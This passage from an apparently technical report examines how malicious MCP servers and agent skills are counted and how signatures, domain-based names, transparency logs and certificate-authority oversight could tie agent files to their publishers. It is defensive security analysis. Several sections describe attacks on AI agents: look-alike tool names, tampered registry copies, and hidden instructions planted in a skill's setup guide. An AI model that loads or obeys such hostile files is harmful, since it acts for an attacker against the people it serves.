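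Other studies count exploitable weaknesses, which a careless developer may leave by accident. Kraishan's scanner searched for patterns such as a server that accepts connections without a login, and flagged 15.2% of servers. Kraishan checked 294 of the flags by hand and judged 165 correct. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examined 10,121 servers, including how several tools could be dangerous together, and produced 27,123 findings. The researchers confirmed 124 of a sample of 150 in an isolated test environment.

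Studies that count only confirmed malicious skills report much lower figures. *MalSkills* (2026) applied an automated detector to about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 400 as malicious, roughly 0.3% of the collection. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined skills' behaviour and confirmed that 157 of 98,380 were malicious, about 0.2%. These are minimum figures, since nobody examined the skills that the detectors did not flag.

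| Study | Sample | What it counted | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | 1,360 MCP servers | Risky capabilities | 27.2% | Not a count of malice |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | Weaknesses in code | 15.2% | 165 of 294 flags checked |
| *Agent Smith in Action* | 10,121 MCP servers | Exploitable tools and combinations | 27,123 findings | 124 of 150 checked |
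| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills | Malicious behaviour | 620 skills | 400 of 620 |

Scanners also differ in how often they flag skills. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and compared the results of several scanners. OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the ClawHub skills it processed, while the most lenient scanner on Skills.sh flagged 3.8%. Of the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

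Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of the skills on Skills.sh, but many of these flags must be false. If 0.3% of the skills are malicious, about 98% of the flags would be wrong even if the scanner caught every malicious skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested the same scanner on skills already known to be malicious or benign. The scanner detected 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. Another scanner in the test detected only 26 of the 80 malicious skills.

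Counts of malicious skills also depend on how scanners' labels are interpreted. *After the Party* (2026) examined ClawHub's scan results and found that one scanner, based on a language model, had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. Treating both labels as "malicious" would raise the count from 1 to 22,863.

Holzbauer and colleagues tried to remove false alarms by comparing flagged skills with the software projects around them, since a skill that handles passwords, for example, is less suspicious inside a password manager. Of 2,887 flagged cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious after the comparison. Two reviewers then inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all 18 benign. But the test left out ClawHub, where the largest known wave of malicious skills had just occurred. It could also miss an attacker who copies an entire project, as the Paperclip attacker did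 a few months later, because the malicious skills would fit the project around them.

Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Attackers upload in bulk, so one campaign can raise a marketplace's share of malicious skills within days, and a clean-up lowers it again. In Koi's February figures, malicious skills made up 12% of ClawHub at the first count and about 8% two weeks later, even though their number had more than doubled. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges that a survey misses whatever a marketplace has already removed.

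Deployers learn more from the number of agents that load malicious files than from the share of files that are malicious. The fake Paperclip skills were a tiny part of the registry, but its trending list recommended them to everyone.

### What a signature would have stopped

The answers below assume that the client requires a signature and actually checks it.

| Failure | Example | Would a valid signature have stopped it? |
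|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | postmark-mcp | Only if the client knew the real publisher's key |
| Stolen account | npm phishing, abandoned GitHub names | Yes, unless the attacker could also use the signing key |
| Change after approval | Fake Paperclip skills, AIR's test | No, because the publisher could sign the new version or change a linked page |
| Altered copy | Variant A, Plugin4Shell | Yes |
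| Hidden instructions | Paperclip setup guide | Only if somebody inserted them after the publisher had signed |
| Authentic file with false content | Variant B | No |

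## Tying a file to its publisher with names and signatures

A signature helps a client only if the client knows the real publisher's key, and no central register lists the publishers of bundles, tools and skills and their keys. The most developed proposal for working without such a register relies on internet domain names, because only one party at a time holds a given domain and that party controls what its web server sends.

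Two related drafts use domains in this way. AI Catalog is a file format in which an organisation lists what it offers to agents, such as MCP servers, skills and datasets. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), the scheme that Google announced in June 2026, builds on AI Catalog by adding rules for naming the entries and searching many catalogues at once. As Google describes it, organisations publish catalogues under their own domains, and registries index the catalogues and answer agents' searches. Once an agent has found a tool, it connects through the tool's own protocol and no longer uses ARD.

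### Names that contain a domain

ARD has no central directory by design. ARD's published rationale is that such directories create administrative bottlenecks and gatekeepers, whereas anyone can check a name that contains a domain. If the trade association owns the domain trade.example, it could call its bundle of duty rates:

```
urn:air:trade.example:rates:duty-2026
```

The first part marks this as an ARD name. The publisher's domain follows, then an optional category, and then a short name for the item. The prefix was originally `urn:ai`. *ARD* (2026), a study by API Evangelist, a research site that follows programming interface standards, found two companies still using the old prefix in July.

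A web address would also contain the domain, but it would break if the association moved its files to another host. The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, draft of May 2026) therefore puts the current location in its own field, separate from the permanent name.

Many developers have no domain. In the draft's example, a developer named Alice publishes a skill as `urn:ai:github.com:alice-dev:pptx-creator`. The domain in this name belongs to GitHub, so Alice cannot put a key there. If she abandons her username, someone else could take it over and publish under the same name.

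### An entry and its trust manifest

The association would put its catalogue at a fixed address on its website. The entry for the duty rates might look like this, with the long values cut short:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:trade.example:rates:duty-2026",
  "displayName": "Import duty rates 2026",
  "type": "application/zip",
  "url": "https://trade.example/duty-2026.zip",
  "version": "1.4",
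  "trustManifest": {
    "identity": "https://trade.example/.well-known/jwks.json",
    "attestations": [{
      "type": "SOC2-Type2",
      "uri": "https://trade.example/reports/soc2.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf"
    }],
    "provenance": [{
      "relation": "publishedFrom",
      "sourceId": "https://trade.example/duty-2026.zip",
      "sourceDigest": "sha256:9f86d081..."
    }],
    "signature": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9..."
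  }
}
```

The trust manifest is an optional block of evidence about the publisher and the file. Everything in it is optional except `identity`.

The client uses `identity` to find the publisher's public key. Here `identity` is the web address of a key file. It can also be an identifier from another system, such as SPIFFE, which companies use to identify their own running software.

`attestations` point to documents in which someone vouches for the publisher or its product. The sample links to a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of how a company protects data. ARD lets agents search for entries by type of attestation, but the publisher supplies the type. Unless the registry has opened the report, a match is no better evidence than a reviewer's name in an OKF header.

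`provenance` records where the file came from, with an optional digest, and `signature` covers the whole manifest except the signature itself.

### Checking the entry

The drafts leave this check optional. A client that wanted to be sure of the duty rates would go through five steps:

1. Compare the domains. The client reads trade.example in the entry's name and again in `identity`. If the two differ, it rejects the manifest.
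2. Fetch the public key. It downloads the key file from the `identity` address and selects the key that the signature names.
3. Put the manifest in canonical form. It removes the `signature` field, sorts the remaining fields and strips out unnecessary spaces.
4. Verify the signature. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the canonical text.
5. Compare the file's digest. It downloads the bundle from `url`, computes the SHA-256 digest and compares it with `sourceDigest`.

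The canonical form is needed because software often rearranges data without changing its meaning. `{"b": 1, "a": 2}` and `{"a":2,"b":1}` contain the same information but have different digests. The second is the canonical form of both, so a registry can reformat an entry without invalidating the signature.

An impostor can pass step 1 by typing trade.example in both places, but the client then fetches the key from the real trade.example, so the impostor's signature fails at step 4. Bu and colleagues give the example of a stranger who claims the name `urn:ai:google.com:tax-agent` but cannot produce any proof from google.com.

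ARD requires only the domain in `identity` to match the entry's name, whereas AI Catalog requires the whole of `identity` to equal the name. A client that applied AI Catalog's rule strictly would reject the sample above and several of ARD's examples. The two drafts also use different names for the field that gives the file's type. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* advises publishers to include both fields.

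Step 5 also has a flaw. ARD defines `sourceDigest` as the digest of the source, but AI Catalog's procedure compares it with the digest of the file that the client downloads. The two match only if the file is an exact copy of its source, so if the association had compiled its bundle from a government dataset and recorded the dataset's digest, the client would reject a good bundle.

### Where the check breaks

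The sample keeps its key on the same server as its catalogue, so an attacker who can rewrite the catalogue can usually rewrite the key file too, as specification.website points out. The attacker can then substitute their own key and sign a false manifest with it, and every step of the check will succeed. The site used to sign its own catalogue this way but stopped. It argues that an unsigned catalogue offers the same guarantee, because the secure connection (HTTPS) already shows that the data came from the domain's server.

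That is true for a client that fetches the catalogue directly from the domain. A client that receives the entry from a registry has a secure connection only to the registry. For that client, a signature can reveal a change made at the registry, even if the key is on the publisher's own server.

To protect against a break-in at the publisher, the key has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. The site suggests three places:

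- a separate server
- the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domains, with the extra signatures known as DNSSEC
- the client itself, if the publisher has supplied the key by another route

For example, the freight firm could ask the association for its key when it first subscribes to the rates, and have its client accept only that key.

Another weakness is that the signature covers the trust manifest but not the rest of the entry. According to the site, somebody could change `url` to the address of a hostile MCP server and the signature would still be valid. For a file, the digest protects against this, because a different file at the new address would fail step 5. But the digest is optional. The signature that specification.website removed had covered three fixed fields and none of the catalogue's entries.

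A digest is less useful for an MCP server. The entry usually points to a short description of the server, and a digest of that description stays the same when the operator changes what the server does.

A domain can also change owners. If the association forgets to renew trade.example, the next owner can publish a catalogue and a new key there and will pass all five steps under the association's old names. The right to use ARD's names lasts only as long as the domain registration, even though the names are supposed to be permanent. A client that stored the old key would detect the change, but it could not distinguish a new owner from the original owner using a new key.

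### The customs case again

For variant A, the altered registry copy, suppose the association's manifest includes the bundle's digest and the client carries out the full check. The altered bundle has a different digest, so the client stops at step 5. If the intruder writes the new digest into the manifest, the signature fails at step 4. Signing the manifest again with another key does not help the intruder, because the client gets its key from trade.example. If the intruder replaced trade.example with their own domain throughout, the check would succeed, but the bundle would no longer appear under the association's name.

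Deleting the manifest would be easier. The entry is still valid without it, and the bundle appears unsigned to the client. Unless the client has a record that the association always signs, it has no basis for rejecting the bundle.

The intruder could also serve last year's bundle with last year's signature. The version number and the date of the last update are outside the manifest, so the intruder can change them to make the old bundle look new. The manifest has no standard expiry field, but OKF's `stale_after` field would help. The digest covers every file in the bundle, so the intruder cannot postpone that date without making the bundle fail step 5.

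An ARD registry can give the client the address of the bundle on trade.example instead of keeping a copy. An intruder at the registry would then have to change the address rather than the file, and a client that compares digests would catch that too.

In variant B, the association's own mistake passes all five steps. The attestations in the drafts' examples would not reveal the error, because they concern matters such as data security and privacy. The format would allow a new kind of attestation in which a customs lawyer confirms the rates in a particular version, but somebody would have to pay the lawyer, and clients would need a way to tell whose confirmation to accept.

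### What ARD leaves to registries and clients

As worded in June 2026, ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* acknowledges these limits, stating that "ARD itself verifies nothing and vouches for no one". The protocol carries claims in a standard form. Registries decide what to list, and clients decide whether to check a claim before they connect. The FAQ adds that a discovery protocol cannot compute safety.

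The same document does place one duty on registries, which is to verify that a catalogue is on the domain it claims or that a cryptographic proof ties it to that domain. A catalogue on untrusted.com therefore can't list tools under google.com. A registry could meet this duty for the association just by fetching the catalogue from trade.example over a secure connection.

This rule is worthwhile because it would stop the crudest impersonation without requiring publishers to sign anything. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp if the attacker had registered a plausible domain and published from there. The rule also does not require the registry to open the listed files, compare digests or test signatures.

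The rule fits badly with the example of Alice. Her catalogue is on alice-dev.github.io, but its entries have names under github.com and hf.co, a domain of the AI company Hugging Face. A registry that applied the rule literally would have to reject her catalogue unless GitHub and Hugging Face supplied some proof on her behalf.

According to Bu and colleagues, a registry by default passes an agent's search query to other registries and merges their results with its own. Each result names its source, but the client may be relying on a domain check by a registry it never chose. A client can instead limit the search to one registry. Each result also has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the request, and the draft forbids software from treating the score as a safety rating.

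ARD was still a proposal in version 0.91 of *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), published on 26 August. The specification has separate sections on tying entries to a publisher's domain and on verification, and it accepts existing catalogues unchanged.

Individual registries can go further than the draft. Google says its commercial Agent Registry verifies trust manifests and lets companies pin a tool to a particular version. In June, Google promised to add publisher authentication soon. These features are for companies that pay for a managed registry, so they offer little protection to someone whose agent searches the open web.

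### Schemes with an issuer or a log

Several other schemes try to supply the independent evidence that a catalogue and key on one server cannot. The simplest, AID, uses a DNS record to show which address is a domain's official agent. Agent Community, which makes AID and so has an interest in the claim, argues that an ARD search result gives a client an address but no proof that the address belongs to the named domain. A signed manifest with a digest does provide some of this proof for files, but the argument holds for a running service when an entry's address is unsigned. An attacker who took over only the association's web server could not change the DNS record.

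The Agent Name Service (ANS) adds two new institutions, a registration authority that records which agent belongs to which domain and a transparency log that keeps a public record of registrations. Certificate authorities and public logs play similar roles for websites. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`, a name that includes the agent's version as well as its domain. A client can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the agent it has reached holds the right key. The project also offers software for verifying a registration receipt offline.

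A log would help with two of the weaknesses described above. An intruder who replaced the key on the association's server would also have to obtain a new registration, and a new owner of trade.example would leave a dated entry that the association or the freight firm could notice. But somebody has to watch the log, and clients have to trust whoever runs the registration authority, which brings back some of the gatekeeping that ARD set out to avoid.

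ANS identifies the agent that a client is talking to, whereas the duty rates in the customs case are a file that may reach the client through several intermediaries. ANS could still confirm that the freight firm was connected to the association's own agent, and the firm could then ask that agent for the file's digest.

The ANS specifications are still drafts. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* describes a plan to extend DNS so that agents can keep the same identity across platforms. GoDaddy, one of the contributors, sells domain names and would benefit if every agent needed one. Its chief strategy and legal officer argued publicly for ANS in November, in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* by Sine (2026).

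The directory run by AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, deals with altered copies more directly by computing each record's address from its contents (AGNTCY, 2026). Any change to a record changes its address, so a client that requests a particular address can check whether it received the right record. The directory also signs and verifies records, and copies them between servers. It can answer ARD searches, so a client could find a tool through ARD and verify its record through the directory.

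An address of this kind identifies one fixed version. When the association corrects its rates, the new record has a new address, and the client needs another way to learn which record is the latest. The directory's records describe agents and tools, so to protect a bundle of duty rates, a record would have to include the bundle's digest.

Lemma's signed extension of OKF and Hetland's Knowledge Context Protocol sign the knowledge itself instead of a catalogue entry, so they suit files that people copy and pass on. For example, the signature can stay with a file of duty rates as it moves between registries, even if the catalogue entry is lost. A name tied to a domain would still be useful for finding the right key. A client that supports only ordinary OKF would probably ignore the signature.

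### Adoption

Very few organisations had published an ARD catalogue by the summer of 2026. At the end of July, API Evangelist looked for one on 43,834 domains of companies that offer programming interfaces. It got responses from 37,751 and found catalogues from nine publishers, or about one for every 4,200 domains that responded. The nine included Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. Four passed ARD's own conformance test, but API Evangelist judged none of them fully conformant. The companies sampled already serve other people's software, so the share across the whole web was probably lower.

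API Evangelist also checked 127 domains belonging to the eleven organisations listed as ARD contributors and found catalogues from only two, Hugging Face and Cisco. Cisco's catalogue came from its sample implementation of ARD and failed the conformance test.

The survey's best catalogue came from Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision tools. It had a domain-based identity and a real SOC 2 attestation, but in place of a signature it had a note that the key was still to come, so even a client that carried out every check would have had no signature to verify.

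There was also little reason to publish. API Evangelist found four registries, none of which referred clients to a registry run by anyone else. It found no client that searched them unless a developer had configured it to. The public registry in the specification's examples did not exist at its stated address. *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, which describes a catalogue that a site owner published in June, reports that a Hugging Face client read the catalogue correctly when pointed at the domain, but that no public registry was crawling the open web.

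These figures are several months old, and publishers have since had more encouragement. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that Google had added a check for ARD to Lighthouse, its free tool for testing websites. The check was also due to appear in Chrome's developer tools, which would bring ARD to the attention of many web developers. One public registry now crawls a list of 100,000 leading domains, according to *ard-publish* (PyPI), the page for an independent publishing tool. The publisher of a site outside that list has to submit it to a registry, or agents that search there will not find it.

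The format has also continued to change. According to the same page, ARD's backers submitted it as three drafts on 30 October to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The catalogue's fixed address is now `/.well-known/ard.json`, whereas API Evangelist had looked for `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. A client that tries only the new address will miss any catalogue still at the old one.

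## How browsers came to police certificate authorities

A name such as `urn:air:trade.example:rates:duty-2026` depends on the web's system for identifying websites. A client that fetches the association's key from trade.example relies on a certificate to know that it has reached the association's server. Certificate authorities (CAs) issue these certificates, and several have done it badly. Browser makers responded by refusing certificates from the worst CAs, and gradually came to regulate the whole industry.

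### How a browser decides to trust a website

Before a CA signs a certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a random code on the website. When somebody later visits trade.example, the browser goes through five steps:

1. The server sends its certificate, which contains the domain, the server's public key, an expiry date and the CA's signature.
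2. The browser compares the domain with the one the user asked for and checks the date.
3. It checks the CA's signature. A CA normally signs with an intermediate key, whose own certificate carries the signature of a more closely guarded root key, so the browser follows a chain of signatures.
4. It looks for the root key in its root store, the list of authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system has chosen to trust.
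5. The server proves that it holds the private key matching the certificate, and the two set up an encrypted connection.

If the chain doesn't end at a root on the list, the browser shows a warning that most visitors will not get past. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each keep a list. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that a CA in practice needs all four to accept it, because websites need to work in every major browser. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a CA applies for a place on Google's list and can lose it by breaking Google's policy for the list.

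The weakness is in step 4, because a browser accepts a certificate for any domain from any CA on its list. Even if the association buys its certificate from a careful CA, an attacker can get a false one for trade.example by deceiving or breaking into a careless CA. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of trusted CAs at about 600 in 2011 and concluded that the system was only as secure as the weakest of them. It also pointed out that websites had little incentive to choose a more secure CA, since doing so wouldn't protect them from a worse CA's mistakes.

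### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also served the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the attack. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered google.com and all its subdomains. On 28 August somebody posted that certificate publicly.

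By then attackers had used the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users in Iran, potentially exposing their messages and passwords. The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked the certificate with DigiNotar, 95% of them in Iran. They treat this as a very rough estimate of the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers didn't make the check.

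Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. DigiNotar had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many existed. Attackers were already using them against real users. The Fox-IT team eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled. Without a complete list, browsers could not block only the false certificates.

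The Dutch government at first asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, because it believed the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla agreed, but a few days later the government withdrew its assurance after an audit, and Mozilla stopped trusting those certificates too. The interior minister then had to tell the public that they could not be sure a government website was the real one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

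DigiNotar did not survive losing its place in browsers. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended its registration with effect from 14 September, about two weeks after Mozilla had acted (*Besluit beëindiging registratie*, 2011). VASCO (2011), DigiNotar's American parent company, announced that a court had declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. VASCO later estimated its own losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, not counting any claims against the parent company.

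An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, yet according to ENISA the company had weak administrator passwords, poor logging and no antivirus software. Browser makers removed DigiNotar too late to help the people in Iran, but other CAs now knew that browser makers could put them out of business and that hiding a break-in made this more likely. Browser makers had not removed Comodo after a similar attack in March 2011. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had contained the damage and reported it immediately.

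Comodo also had about a quarter of the world market. ENISA noted that removing a CA of that size would disrupt so many websites that it might be too large to fail.

### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec, which sold certificates under several well-known brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, was the first CA of that size to lose browsers' trust. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation that followed found more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates, although Symantec put the number at 127. According to the technology site gHacks, Google also objected that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about the problem.

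Google announced its intention to act in March 2017, and after months of public argument it settled on a gradual removal. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that the timetable was meant to leave reasonable time for a transition. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the stages:

| Chrome version | Symantec certificates that Chrome stopped accepting |
|---|---|
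| 65 (March 2018) | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
| 66 (April 2018) | Those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest |
| 70 (October 2018) | All others from Symantec's old systems |

Website owners had to replace their certificates or lose visitors. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the first stage took effect, according to The SSL Store (2017).

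Chrome withdrew its trust in Entrust in 2024, although there was no known attack. In a statement of 27 June, quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, Google's Chrome security team cited six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress. According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications" and that customers' certificates were secure. Both statements may be accurate, because Google was judging whether Entrust would handle a serious incident properly and used its record with minor ones as evidence.

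The removal affected only new certificates. Chrome rejected those issued after 11 November 2024, Apple those after 15 November and Mozilla those after 30 November, according to DigiCert, which was offering replacement certificates. A website with an Entrust certificate from October could keep it until it expired and then, as Google (2024) advised, switch to another CA on Chrome's list. In 2025 Google took similar action against two smaller CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, for certificates issued after the end of July, according to Qualys' *Google Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa & Netlock Certificates* (2025).

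Punishing a large CA is much easier if browsers reject only certificates issued after a set date, because no working website breaks immediately. But a CA writes the date on its own certificates, so a dishonest one could backdate them. With Entrust, the browsers avoided this problem by using a date from outside the CA, taken from the public logs that engineers introduced after the DigiNotar attack.

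### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's false certificates stayed secret because only the attacker and the victims' browsers ever saw them. Certificate Transparency makes every new certificate public, so that the owner of a domain can discover one it never asked for. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the main parts. They work together as follows:

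1. The CA sends the new certificate to several public logs, which independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The CA attaches the timestamps. Most modern browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its list. The logs are append-only, meaning that the operator can add entries but cannot change or delete any without leaving evidence.
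5. Programs called monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates in their names.

The append-only property comes from a tree of digests. Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator computes a digest of each certificate, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains at the top. The operator signs and publishes this top digest, which would change if anyone altered any of the certificates.

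To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three digests: one for certificate 4, one for the pair 1 and 2, and one for the group 5 to 8. An auditor computes the digest of certificate 3, combines it with these three in turn, and checks that the result equals the signed top digest. This inclusion proof shows that the operator kept the promise in the timestamp. Doubling the log's size adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log with a billion certificates needs about thirty. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

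None of this prevents a CA from issuing a false certificate, and somebody has to read the log to discover one. In September 2025, it emerged that Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells a monitoring service, had not been checking the logs properly for certificates issued for one of its best-known addresses.

Cloudflare runs a public directory service at the internet address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up domains. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. It revoked some within minutes, but three were still valid in September 2025. All twelve were in the public logs, and by then the first had been there for more than eighteen months.

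The security researcher Youfu Zhang reported the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, according to CyberInsider. By then, Cloudflare's staff had misjudged two private reports about them. Cloudflare said it had not noticed the certificates earlier because its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that cover IP addresses. It also said it received far more alerts about its many domains than people could review, so it had left alerts off for some of them.

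Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software had never trusted Fina, but Microsoft did, so Windows users were exposed to the errors of a CA that hardly any website used. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina system involved, a negligible share of the world total. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that looks up domains does not require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have issued these without logging them.

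### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

Once someone discovers a false certificate, the CA is supposed to revoke it, in some cases within 24 hours. Browsers then have to learn of the revocation. Originally, they either downloaded a list of revoked certificates from the CA or asked the CA's server about each certificate while connecting to a site.

Neither method worked well. A page may load content from dozens of domains, and checking each one's certificate slows it down. If the CA's server does not respond, the browser has to either block a site that is probably genuine or continue without an answer, and many browsers continued. An attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can also block the check, so it tended to fail in the situation it was meant for. CAs have also been slow to revoke certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) observes that revocation does not consistently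 happen on time, even when a rule sets a deadline for a known group of certificates.

An expiry date is more dependable, because the browser can check it without asking anybody. The same ballot therefore shortens certificates' lives in stages, which *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
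| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By the last stage, a CA may also rely on a check of domain control for only ten days. When a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it, and shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the time in which that owner could impersonate the new one.

Once certificates last only 47 days, website owners will have to replace them about eight times a year, and in practice they will need software to do it. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a warning from TWCA, a Taiwanese CA, that sites without such software might give up encryption. The warning is somewhat plausible because browsers show a milder message for an unencrypted site than for an expired certificate. A 47-day lifetime also leaves an attacker plenty of time, since the attack in Iran lasted only weeks.

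### The CA/Browser Forum

The CA/Browser Forum, which adopted this schedule, is a voluntary group of CAs and software makers that writes the basic rules for website certificates. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes among CAs and a majority among the makers of browsers and similar software. In April 2025, 25 CAs voted for the shorter lifetimes and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for them.

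The CAs can vote down a rule in the Forum, but the browser makers can impose it without their consent. CAs must follow the Forum's rules because the four root programmes require it, and each programme can add rules of its own. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cut certificate lifetimes to about thirteen months. Apple then announced that its software would reject certificates with longer lifetimes issued from September 2020, and the industry had to comply. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced further tightening of Mozilla's own policy, with stricter requirements for transparency, documentation and audits.

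### The dispute over Article 45

European legislators objected to the lack of any formal check on browser makers' power. They also wanted certificates to carry more information. An ordinary certificate shows that a server belongs to trade.example but not which association or company owns the domain. Since 2014 the EU has promoted "qualified" certificates that name the legal person behind a website, but browsers gave them no special recognition.

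In 2024 the European Union revised eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 now requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, and it rules out mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. Under Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautions against particular certificates but must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

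The legislators argue that people doing business online should be able to see whom they are dealing with, and that public authorities should decide who is fit to confirm it. Qualified providers undergo audits and state supervision and have liability obligations. Supporters also argued that nobody could appeal against a browser maker's decision, and that some browser makers issue certificates to their own cloud customers and so regulate their competitors. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wanted qualified providers to be entirely exempt from the browsers' root programmes.

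Browser makers and many security researchers saw the article as a danger to everyone's encryption. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) argued that it would hinder browsers from enforving security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023) describes an open letter, with 504 signatories from 39 countries, which warned that one member state's mistake or deliberate abuse would affect citizens in all the others. The risk follows from the weakness in step 4, because a CA that browsers must accept could issue a certificate for any site and help a government intercept that site's traffic. ESD (2023), whose experts supported the article, replied that Mozilla was the only browser maker to have signed the industry's statement of protest. This reply was weak because Google had published its own objections three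 days earlier.

The Internet Governance Project (2023) argued that the number of audits mattered less than who makes the decision and how quickly it follows a failure. The DigiNotar case favours the browsers on both counts. DigiNotar was regularly audited as an issuer of qualified certificates, but a government's assurance about it proved wrong within days, and the regulator acted after the browsers did. Browser makers have sometimes been slow too. Google took about three years to remove Symantec completely and tolerated Entrust's failures for six years.

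The two sides have since found a technical compromise. The revised regulation states that browser makers remain free to secure connections as they think best. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which applies from 6 January 2027, allows a qualified certificate to be bound to another certificate. *Root Causes 539* (Callan and Soroko, 2025) describes a design of this kind, in which one certificate authenticates the domain and a separate one contains the organisation's details for the browser to display. An untrustworthy provider of the second certificate could show a false company name but could not use the certificate to decrypt anybody's traffic.

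Firefox has supported qualified certificates since version 153, released in July 2026. The feature is on by default on desktop but not on Android, according to Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. The rule against extra requirements remains, so a browser maker and a national supervisor could still disagree about whether to display a particular provider's certificates.

### What carries over to agent files

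Agent clients already benefit from browsers' policing of CAs whenever they fetch a catalogue or a key over a secure connection. They benefit less than browsers do, because ordinary programming libraries generally do not require a certificate to be in a public log. The freight firm's agent might therefore accept a false certificate for trade.example that Chrome would reject.

A public log like the one in ANS could also list signed bundles, so that the association could spot any bundle in its name that it had not issued. Cloudflare's experience suggests that a small trade association would need to pay somebody to watch the log. Alerts would have to be specific enough for a busy person to act on.

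Short-lived signatures could limit the misuse of old copies. If the association's signature on the duty rates expired after a week, nobody could pass off an outdated bundle as current for longer than that, and the client would not have to ask whether the association had withdrawn it. The association would need software to sign the bundle again every week, even when nothing had changed. The short expiry would also be awkward for anyone who wants to keep the file as evidence.

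The European compromise's separation of domain and owner is also useful. A client can find the right key from the name trade.example alone, but a freight firm that wants its $80,000 back needs to know which legal person to pursue.

However, a CA can automatically test whether someone controls a domain, and a false certificate is plain evidence that the CA failed. Nobody can test as automatically whether a duty rate is correct or a skill is safe. In variant B, where the association itself publishes the wrong rate, every body that vouched for the association's identity would have done its job correctly.

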